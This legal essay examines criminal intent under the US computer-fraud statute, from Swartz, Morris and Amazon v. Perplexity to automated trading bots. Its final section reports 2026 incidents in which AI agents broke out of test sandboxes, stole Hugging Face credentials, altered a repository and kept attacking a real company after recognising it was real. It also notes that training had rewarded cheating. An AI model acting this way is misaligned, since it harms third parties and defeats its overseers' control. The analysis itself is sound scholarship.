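Prosecutors hoped to show Swartz's intent with a short essay he had posted online more than two years before the downloads. In *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, Swartz (2008) called sharing academic knowledge "a moral imperative" and urged readers to copy information and give it to the world. One sentence closely matches the later accusation: "We need to download scientific journals and upload them to file sharing networks." He also praised people for "sneaking through holes and climbing over fences".

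Secret Service agents asked Swartz's friends about the essay, according to Techdirt's *Secret Service Interviewed Aaron Swartz's Friends About Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2013). Elliot Peters, Swartz's last lawyer, said that prosecutors had subpoenaed several versions from the Internet Archive and seemed to be planning to use the essay to prove that Swartz meant to post the JSTOR articles online. His remarks appear in *DOJ Used the Open Access Guerilla Manifesto*, a post on emptywheel, a blog about law and national security. The post also quotes a news report that a Justice Department representative told congressional staff that the essay showed malicious intent.

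Prosecutors could have used the essay as evidence for three of the four meanings. Its sentence about journals suggests a plan to publish. Its praise for climbing fences suggests the writer understood that owners would object. Its appeal to moral duty supplies an unselfish motive.

The manifesto, however, has weaknesses as proof of a plan in 2010. Swartz was not the only author. Norton, who did the final editing, told the MIT reviewers that she did not know who the other authors were or who wrote which part. In a November 2012 court filing, prosecutors wrote only that Swartz had "actively participated in drafting" it. emptywheel's *DOJ Invoked Aaron Swartz' Manifesto To Justify Investigative Methods* notes that they quoted the general line about copying information and left out the more damaging one about journals. It also argues that most of what the manifesto recommends is legal. That seems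 too generous, since putting a purchased database on the web could easily infringe copyright. Still, general advocacy is weak evidence of what someone planned to do with a particular set of files.

The main rival explanation is that Swartz wanted the articles for research. Abelson and colleagues describe an earlier project in which he helped Shireen Barday, a Stanford law student, study payments to academics by organisations with an interest in their work. He wrote one script to download articles from the legal database Westlaw and another to extract the funding sources from their footnotes. His Harvard fellowship also concerned money and institutional corruption. He might have wanted to analyse JSTOR articles in a similar way, perhaps to show how much of the work JSTOR charged for was publicly funded.

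Prosecutors countered in the superseding indictment that Swartz could have used JSTOR through Harvard for legitimate research. But JSTOR's ban on automated downloading covered Harvard users too, so a Harvard account would not have given him permission to copy the whole archive either. The MIT reviewers raise the better objection that JSTOR already offered researchers a data service that could have supplied some of the information for such a study.

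Swartz may also not have decided whether to release the articles. Carl Malamud, an open-government campaigner who had worked with him, was convinced that he had not, and that he would have analysed them at length first. In 2008 Swartz had downloaded about 20 million pages of federal court records and donated them to Malamud's organisation. The two men then searched the records for private details that should have been removed, such as social security numbers, and reported what they found to 31 courts. The FBI investigated and nobody was charged. The episode shows that Swartz was willing to publish a huge archive, but also that he and Malamud checked for harm, and the records were all in the public domain.

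On this evidence, Swartz plausibly planned to distribute at least some of the articles, but the manifesto alone would probably not have proved this beyond reasonable doubt. The emptywheel post on the manifesto argues that if he had wanted the articles only for his own research, prosecutors would have struggled to call the downloading a crime. That is right about fraud, because private research would have cost JSTOR little or nothing, but wrong about obtaining information under (a)(2), because entering without authorisation and copying files is an offence whatever the person plans to do with them.

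### Whether a good motive should reduce punishment

When prosecutors announced the charges, Ortiz dismissed the importance of a profit motive, saying in the US Department of Justice press release that selling stolen material and giving it away were equally harmful to the victim. The harm may be equal, but Congress set a longer maximum sentence for people who break in for financial gain.

A sincere motive can also count against a defendant. Kerr argued that Swartz should have received the lightest punishment that would have stopped him from breaking the law for his cause again, and he took the manifesto as evidence that Swartz was committed to breaking it. He thought six months in prison might have been more than necessary. He also distinguished Swartz's conduct from traditional civil disobedience, in which people break a law openly and accept the penalty.

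James Boyle replied on his blog, The Public Domain, that Kerr's approach would mean the harshest sentences for the people with the firmest principles. He asked what punishment would have been enough to stop Martin Luther King or Rosa Parks. In his view, courts treat sincere protesters more leniently partly because they are not seeking profit and have sometimes turned out to be right. Boyle has the better argument about how much motive should count, although Kerr's point about secrecy counts somewhat against Swartz, who hid his laptop and his face. Judging by motive therefore helps Swartz only if sincere belief is a reason for mercy.

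### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Department of Justice's current written instructions to federal prosecutors on when to bring CFAA charges, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, date from May 2022. Before charging someone with access "without authorization", prosecutors must conclude that nobody with the power to do so had authorised the defendant to access the computer under any circumstances. They must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, although the text of (a)(2) leaves it uncertain whether the offence requires that knowledge.

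Prosecutors can prove that knowledge with an unambiguous message to the defendant, technology meant to keep people out (even if it failed), or the defendant's own words and behaviour. They may not bring a case just because someone broke a public website's terms of service. If this policy had existed in 2011, it would probably have ruled out charges for the first night of Swartz's downloads. The October downloads would have been less clear-cut. Swartz disguised the laptop, which is the sort of behaviour that shows knowledge, but prosecutors would still have had to explain why a guest on an open network had no authorisation under any circumstances.

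With the 2022 revision, the Department of Justice also announced a new rule that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. Under its narrow definition, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must take care to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of machine or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

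Under this rule, motive can affect whether prosecutors bring charges. If an extortionist and a tester exploit the same flaw in the same way, a prosecutor should charge the extortionist but not the tester. Prosecutors must also weigh how much a case would deter others and whether the intrusion was part of a larger crime, both of which can involve the defendant's aims. But the policy is guidance for the government's lawyers. It does not bind courts or give defendants enforceable rights, so a judge could not dismiss a charge merely because the prosecutor had ignored it. Victims who bring civil suits do not have to follow it either.

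### One script, four operators

Suppose a publisher keeps an archive of articles on a private server, and a former contractor's password still works. Four people each run an identical script that logs in with the password and copies every article. The first three know that the publisher has barred them. The fourth has an email from the publisher granting access, and had no reason to suspect that a clerk had sent it to the wrong person.

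| Operator | Intent to access | Knowledge that access is not permitted | Further result intended | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Yes | Yes | Selling the articles | Money |
| Protester | Yes | Yes | Publishing the articles | Belief that knowledge should be free |
| Researcher | Yes | Yes | A private study of who funded the work | Scholarship |
| Mistaken user | Yes | No | Reading the articles for work | Doing the job |

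If the test is intent to access, all four are equally to blame, including the mistaken user with the email. If the test is knowledge, only the mistaken user is innocent. If the test is harmful further intent, the researcher is innocent, but the thief is to blame and the protester probably is too, since free copies could draw away the publisher's subscribers. If the test is motive, most people would blame the thief most, sympathize more with the researcher, and disagree about the protester depending on what they think of the cause.

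Current law combines these tests. The thief, the protester and the researcher all committed the basic offence of obtaining information. The thief's maximum sentence is five years because of the financial gain. The other two could face the same maximum if the articles were worth more than $5,000. The good-faith rule does not help the researcher, because a study of funding does not test a security flaw. If the researcher had run the script to check whether old passwords still worked, and had been careful with the articles, a prosecutor should probably decline the case. The mistaken user might be at risk under the least demanding reading of the statute, but federal prosecutors' policy would keep them from bringing charges.

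### Swartz and the companies under each meaning

Swartz is easiest to defend when judged by motive, because he does not seem to have wanted money, whichever account of his plans is right. The AI companies are harder to defend by motive because they build products for sale, though they could reply that they test dangerous abilities partly to make their models safer.

Judging by intent to access reverses the result. Swartz meant to enter the systems he entered, whereas Johnson reports that no human at OpenAI or Anthropic directed or asked an agent to hack anyone, or even suggested it. Johnson cites the Justice Department's knowledge requirement as another obstacle to prosecution. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson he would not turn to a CFAA charge under the current statute.

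Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known what its models might do. But the charging policy requires more than knowing that an agent might break into some computer. The company must be aware, at the time, of the facts that made a particular access unauthorised, and it may not even know that the access is happening. Kajunju's argument would work better as a case for recklessness.

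The good-faith research rule does not fit the companies well either. It protects people who access a computer solely to study a security flaw. A company can hardly claim that purpose for access it says it never intended.

Someone who wants to excuse both Swartz and the companies therefore has to use "intent" in two senses. The main argument for Swartz is about his motive, while the companies' main argument is that they never intended the access. "They meant no harm" could be said of both, but it would not have been a defence to the five counts of obtaining information against Swartz, and whether it is true of him depends on what he planned to do with the articles.

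People who would excuse Swartz but punish the companies have a different problem. A commercial motive can lengthen a sentence, but it cannot replace a missing element of the offence. Paul Ohm, the law professor cited above on *Van Buren*, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the July intrusions would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". He is probably right, but an employee who did those things would have known about the break-in and intended it, so the substitution also supplies the missing mental element.

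## When a program's acts count as its operator's

Ohm's substitution of "OpenAI employee" for "AI agent" puts a human being where there was only software. The extension view gets to a human being differently, by treating whatever a program does as something its operator did. The argument has four steps:

1. Software is not a person in law, so it cannot commit an offence itself.
2. Whatever software does must therefore be some person's act.
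3. That person is whoever ran the software.
4. A court judging how culpable the act was should therefore examine that person's state of mind.

Most people would accept this argument for a simple tool. If a burglar flies a drone through a window and uses it to take a ring, the burglar has stolen the ring. The argument is harder to apply when several parties help run the program, or when the program picks a method that nobody had considered.

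### Whether software could be the offender

The clearest authority for treating software as a tool is the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* The court started from the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which it took to mean a person. It cited a dictionary and a definition from the criminal code's chapter on firearms, which covers individuals, companies and other associations. The CFAA has its own definition of "person", which ends with the words "legal or other entity". A lawyer might argue that "other entity" includes an AI agent, but a court would probably reject that because everything else on the list is a human being or an organisation.

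*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) discusses Gabriel Hallevy's argument that courts could convict an AI system that meets every element of an offence, just as they convict corporations. The comparison has some force, since corporations are not human either. Abbott and Sarch think there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but they reject the idea because it would require radical changes to the law. They expect that modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits.

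*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026), by the software developer Laurie Voss, responds to a writer for the legal news site Above the Law who argued that OpenAI's models meant to get into Hugging Face, and that this purpose is what the statute requires. Voss objects that this amounts to granting the models personhood. If a model is only a tool, it has no purpose in law, so a prosecutor could not avoid the objection by charging OpenAI and relying on the model's purpose.

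Even if software cannot be the offender, it doesn't follow that somebody else is. When lightning burns down a barn, nobody has committed arson. Abbott and Sarch use the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases in which a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. A defender of the extension view can reply that programs differ from lightning because somebody starts them. That is a good reason to look for a person, and in one of the first prosecutions under the CFAA that person was easy to find.

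### The worm that spread too fast

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at MIT. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. The worm could get into a computer through flaws in two programs, one that handled mail and one that gave out information about users. It could also guess passwords, or use a feature that let people on one machine into another without a password.

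Morris meant the worm to take up little computing time and to escape notice. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, and normally did not install a second one. He worried that other programmers would block it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway one in every seven times a machine reported one. The worm checked the same machines far more often than he expected, so copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A friend at Harvard helped Morris send out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged for the message to arrive in time.

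The provision then in force punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as the access. On that reading, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers, which he plainly did not.

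The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected Morris's argument. It found the punctuation inconclusive and looked at the statute's history. A 1984 offence had used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and again for what the intruder did to the information. The 1986 provision had "intentionally" before the access and no mental element before the damage, and the court took the omission as deliberate. It also relied on a Senate report explaining that Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to catch people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files without permission and to spare those who stumbled in. That concern was about entry, so the court had no reason to extend the word to the damage. Morris's conviction stood, as did his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

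Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had used the mail and user-information programs for something other than their intended function. He had also designed the worm to spread to computers on which he had no account.

Morris designed the worm to spread without his choosing individual machines, and he could not have listed the ones it entered, but the court readily treated him as the person who accessed them. He meant the worm to enter strangers' computers, and it did not matter which ones. The case therefore supports treating a program's entries into computers as its operator's acts, even after the operator has lost control of the program.

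*Morris* is less help against a company whose AI agent escapes from a closed test. Morris misjudged how many copies of his worm there would be, whereas the company, by its own account, misjudged whose computers its agent would enter. To use *Morris*, a prosecutor would have to show that the company meant its software to get into other people's machines. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), similarly doubts that the July break-ins violated the CFAA, because no human decided to break in. He adds that the worm did real damage and the AI agents did not. The amount of damage mattered in Morris's case because his offence required it, but the offence of obtaining information under (a)(2) does not.

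### Who went into Amazon's store

Morris wrote the worm, started it and gave it its task, so he was clearly the one running it. It is less clear who is running an AI agent when a company supplies it and keeps sending it instructions while a customer decides what to use it for. Amazon's suit against Perplexity depended on that question.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

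Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and told Perplexity again afterwards. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, the line of text that identifies the software making a request to a website. Amazon could have used that information to block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, issued a temporary order that, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), barred the company from using Comet's agent to make purchases on Amazon. She had called the decision close in an earlier tentative ruling. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law-and-technology publication, traces her distinction between a user's consent and a platform's authorisation to a decade-old case about social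 media.

That case was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered users' contacts from several social networks onto one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to be sent to its users' friends on Facebook, and it continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA from then on, even though its users had given it permission. It compared the company to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can bar that person whatever the friend says. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the rule is that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords.

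Amazon's position looked strong under that precedent because Amazon had warned Perplexity more than once. Judge Eric Tung's analogy at the June hearing also seemed to favour Amazon. Stockopedia quotes him as suggesting that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

Each side used a version of the extension view. Neither held the software itself responsible, but they disagreed about who was running it. Perplexity argued that the Assistant has no intent "apart from what the user directs it to do", so any intent belongs to the user. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its actions are Perplexity's.

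The Ninth Circuit treated the user, rather than Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. It relied on *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system, and on the fact that Perplexity's own machines never communicated with Amazon's. In the court's view, receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entry. The court also distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, and had spent most of their analysis on whether it had permission.

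The court also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the break-in, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted to expose ordinary shoppers to such charges.

### How much the architecture should matter

In *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray draws on the ruling to advise AI companies that they are less likely to face CFAA claims if the user's device remains the point of contact with other people's systems. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a third party's servers without going through the user's device. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as technically sound because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

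The architecture is relevant but an unstable basis for deciding who did something. Suppose Perplexity moved the browser to a data centre and streamed the picture to the customer's screen. The customer would type the same request and Perplexity's servers would choose the same clicks, but Perplexity's machine, rather than the customer's, would contact Amazon. It is hard to see why that should shift responsibility from the customer to Perplexity.

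*Morris* also suggests that the source of a request cannot settle the matter alone. Many of the worm's later break-ins came from computers it had already infected. The owners of those computers were victims, and nobody would say that they had broken into the next machine, because they had not asked the worm to do anything. Who directs the software must therefore count as well as whose computer sends the request, and Amazon's best argument was about who directed the software.

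Amazon made that argument more sharply when it asked for a new hearing before eleven of the court's judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon said that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system may then pick Amazon, present the customer's stored login details and click through the secured pages. Amazon said such a user "never chose to visit the Amazon store".

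This is a problem for both the extension view and the ruling. If the customer is the operator, the customer entered Amazon's store. But someone who asked for paper towels and never thought about Amazon can hardly have entered it intentionally. Perplexity built the system that picked the store, but no employee there chose Amazon for that customer. The court did not have to address this because it had already found that Perplexity was probably not the one accessing the site.

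The court's treatment of California law is less convincing. The state's computer-crime statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone or something else to access it. Perplexity's instructions look very much like a cause of what the browser does next. The court answered that the question is still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user. But two people can cause the same event, and the court did not explain why Perplexity was not one of them.

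### What the Ninth Circuit left open

The judges limited their ruling to the Assistant's use of Amazon's site on the evidence so far, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers. They also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. ZwillGen points out that the appeal concerned a preliminary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-access claims.

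Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post on the ruling, expects courts to scrutinize how companies help their agents' users. He predicts that past some "undefined and currently invisible line", the law will treat the company as the one acting. He compares the case with a 2007 dispute in which Ticketmaster beat RMG. As he understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He asks whether, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers. He also asks what Amazon can now do to Perplexity's users. The court noted only that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

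On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Because the judges tied their ruling to the evidence before them, new evidence about the servers could reopen the question of who accesses Amazon's store.

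The ruling would do little to help an AI laboratory whose agent broke into another company during an internal test. The laboratory built the agent, set the task and ran the test itself, so it could not attribute the break-in to a customer and would do better to argue about intent.

### Looking for intent in the design

A program may act thousands of times a minute, long after anyone last thought about it. A court examining a person's state of mind therefore has to decide which moment to examine. In two cases about automated trading, the courts looked back to the program's design.

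Michael Coscia traded commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods at a set price on a later date. In 2011 he used two programs that placed a small order he wanted to fill and, on the other side of the market, large orders he did not want to fill. To buy at a low price, for example, a program would place large offers to sell, which pushed the price down by making it look as though supply had risen. Once the small purchase had gone through, the program cancelled the large orders, then did the same in reverse to sell at a higher price. The cycle took a fraction of a second. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

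Federal law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, upheld Coscia's conviction and three-year sentence even though he did not personally decide to place or cancel each order. The court relied largely on how his programs worked. They cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, or as soon as anyone began to fill them. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 per cent of the large ones.

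Coscia objected that many honest traders cancel most of their orders. The court replied that honest traders place orders they are willing to fill under some conditions, while his programs cancelled the large orders whenever there was a risk of filling them. Coscia already had this intent when he commissioned the design, and each order carried it out. The extension view works well here because a person chose the feature that made the orders illegal.

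The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a different problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a civil case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut its platform off from outside market data, and few orders were left on the exchange. B2C2's software then used an emergency price of ten bitcoin per unit of the currency ether, about 250 times the market rate, which B2C2 co-founder Maxime Boonen had written into it. Quoine's platform, which was automatically closing out two other customers' positions, bought ether for them at that price. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

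Quoine argued that the sales were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But no one at B2C2 knew about the sales when they happened. The majority held that for a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. It looked at what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the software made the contracts. It asked whether he had programmed the price knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and had meant to exploit the mistake. The judges found that he had not, so Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

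One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong. This test suits software that nobody can fully predict, because it does not depend on what a programmer foresaw. It works for a court deciding whether to undo a bargain, but it would not help in a criminal trial, because what people realise afterwards cannot show what they intended at the time.

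*Quoine* also shows a difficulty in examining the mind of "whoever ran the software". The majority looked at the programmer, Boonen, who happened also to be a founder of the company running the program. In *Coscia* the defendant was the trader who had commissioned the program, and the programmer was a witness. Both cases depended on who had chosen the relevant feature. That was again easy to establish for Swartz's script, because he had written the setting that skipped JSTOR's terms page.

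With an AI agent, there may be no person who intended what the program did. Suppose a trading firm tells an agent to make as much profit as possible, and the agent works out for itself that it can move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them. The orders are the firm's, since the firm runs the agent and trades through its own account. But nobody at the firm asked for decoy orders or wrote a rule for cancelling them. A prosecutor could look at the firm's instructions, the data it used for training and what it did after seeing the first results. If those show no sign of intent, the prosecutor can't prove it the way it was proved against Coscia. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated a version of this problem, but did not decide how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

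### The bot that bought ecstasy

A Swiss art project is a closer example of a program committing a crime its operators did not specify. The collective !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random items from hidden online markets and have them shipped to a gallery for an exhibition. The purchases included a Hungarian passport and, according to Voss, ten ecstasy pills. Police seized the program and its purchases in 2015. Voss writes that the police kept everything for three months, then dropped the case and returned all but the drugs.

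One of the artists, Domagoj Smoljo, had told *The Guardian* that the group was responsible for everything the bot did because the group had executed the code. This is the extension view stated plainly, and it fits the facts. The artists sent a bot that shopped at random to markets well known for selling drugs, so they must have realised that it might buy some. They also exhibited the pills, which was their own act rather than the bot's.

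The authorities let the artists off because of their purpose, not because software had made the purchase. Abbott and Sarch quote the prosecutor's explanation that possessing the ecstasy was "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate". The case is therefore weak evidence that the law cannot hold the people behind a bot responsible, though writers sometimes cite it for that.

Abbott and Sarch change the facts to make the problem harder. Their imaginary "Random Shopper" buys necessities for student rooms and improves through machine learning. Its developers at first let it buy only from Amazon, but it learns from its users that other sites are cheaper and that people define necessities more broadly. One day it buys ecstasy, in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch ask whether the developers, the owners or the users should be criminally liable,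 and what should happen if there are no owners or users.

Under the extension view, a student who started the program and gave it its task is the buyer of the drugs. But because the student wanted towels and a desk lamp, a prosecutor who had to prove that the student knowingly bought a controlled substance would fail, even if the law attributed the purchase to the student.

### The bot that robs a bank

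Voss gives an example where that result seems intolerable. In it, Voss builds a bot and tells it only to earn as much money as it can, and the bot robs a bank. Voss insists that somebody must have committed a crime, because Voss built the bot, gave it a goal, started it and ended up with the money.

The intuition is strong, and the extension view explains part of it. Voss ran the bot, so the robbery is attributable to Voss and not to the machine. But in *Carter v. United States* (2000) the Supreme Court held that a person commits federal bank robbery only if he knows that he is taking property by force or intimidation. Voss would not have known that anyone was taking anything from a bank. If Voss kept the money after finding out where it came from, however, a court could judge that decision.

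Voss's instructions to the bot would be important evidence. An order to rob a particular bank would prove intent. An order to make money and rob a bank if necessary probably would too, because courts can count a conditional plan as intent, as the Supreme Court did in *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacking case. An order to make as much money as possible contains no plan to rob anything. People who set a goal usually leave most of the limits unsaid, and they haven't decided to use a method just because they didn't rule it out. So Masnick seems too hasty in writing that the AI agents in the July break-ins were doing what their operators had asked, which was to reach a goal "by any means necessary".

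Voss considers several ways of filling the gap and finds that none works under current law. Someone who orders a dog to attack is guilty even though the dog has no criminal intent, but only because that person wanted the attack. Employers can be liable for what their staff do, but a bot is not an employee. Voss is most sympathetic to a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that legal intent has never been just a description of what is in someone's head. Courts already infer and impute intent to decide who is responsible, so Gervais and Nay think the law could attribute an AI system's conduct to the humans behind it without making the system a legal person.

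Gervais and Nay are right that courts infer intent, but courts need evidence about the defendant to do so. The Seventh Circuit inferred Coscia's intent from features he had requested. A court that imputed an intent to rob to someone who had never considered robbery would be creating the missing element of the crime. A legislature might have good reasons to hold the bot's owner liable for the robbery, but it would need to defend them openly, because the fact that the owner ran the bot does not supply them.

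A script and an agent therefore differ most at the last step of the argument, where the court considers the operator's state of mind. A person who writes a script to rob a bank has to think of the bank, the way in and the way out, and the script itself would help prove that they did. Voss could start the money-making bot without foreseeing any of this.

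## AI agents that broke into systems unasked

Between April and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and others entered real computers that nobody had asked them to enter. Some were taking hacking tests, so their operators had told them to break into something, but others were only looking up statistics. The actions of the agents looking up statistics look more like Swartz's, but a prosecutor would find it harder to show that their operators wanted a break-in.

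### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model it did not plan to release. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the task as writing working attacks on known software flaws. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop people from using the models for hacking. It ran them in a sandbox, a test environment with no direct route to the internet.

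In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it wanted the agents to find and exploit each flaw themselves. Instead, they searched for the answers. No model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, so some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

Agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, so it was a likely place to find answers. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle the company's datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They took more credentials, four private code repositories and some private test material, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. They also altered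 a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, the company's later technical account lists about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with about two and a half days of that period spent inside its network. Published accounts differ on the duration partly because they measure it from different events. They also differ on the number of agents, but this matters little in law because one company ran them all.

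Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It also alerted the FBI, according to PBS (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems. A day later, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. By this account, nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening, although staff had already caught agents breaking into the company's internal systems during the same kind of test.

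A prosecutor could argue that the agents caused damage under the CFAA, although Masnick thought that they, unlike the Morris worm, had done no real damage. The Act's definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data or systems, and the agents altered a repository and created processes with high privileges. Hugging Face's costs of investigating and of replacing stolen credentials would count as loss.

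The agents also clearly lacked permission, at least for Hugging Face's private servers. A password still restricts access after a user has carelessly published it, because everyone else knows that it belongs to someone. The agents' use of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, is less clear-cut. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the customer had left the application open for anyone on the internet to run code. On Kerr's view, which depends on authentication, running code there may have been authorized. However, OpenAI reports that its agent went on to take full control of the customer's container, the closed-off space in which the application ran, and the customer presumably never meant to allow that.

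The state of mind is much harder to establish. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company has an obvious interest in describing them this way, but outsiders have supported the description. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that breaking into another firm was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

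A court following *Coscia* would look for intent in the design. It would find that OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that the training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to rebuild a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it, and was rewarded for the copy. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

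These facts help explain the break-in, but they differ from Coscia's request for something that would act "like a decoy". OpenAI says it found these patterns by reviewing training records after the incident, and there is no sign that anyone there had wanted them. Rewarding cheating by mistake may show poor supervision, but it does not show that the company's purpose was to enter Hugging Face's computers.

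In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argued that OpenAI had presented a failure of its own controls as a triumph of its technology. In her view, the models got out because "someone left the door open". She was writing a month before the technical report, which describes agents exploiting previously unknown flaws, so carelessness does not fully explain how they got out. Even if the company was careless, that would support a negligence claim far better than a charge that requires intentional access.

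### Anthropic's tests and the effect of an honest mistake

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude, its AI model, had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a "capture the flag" task in which the model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet.

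In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and attacked it. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued.

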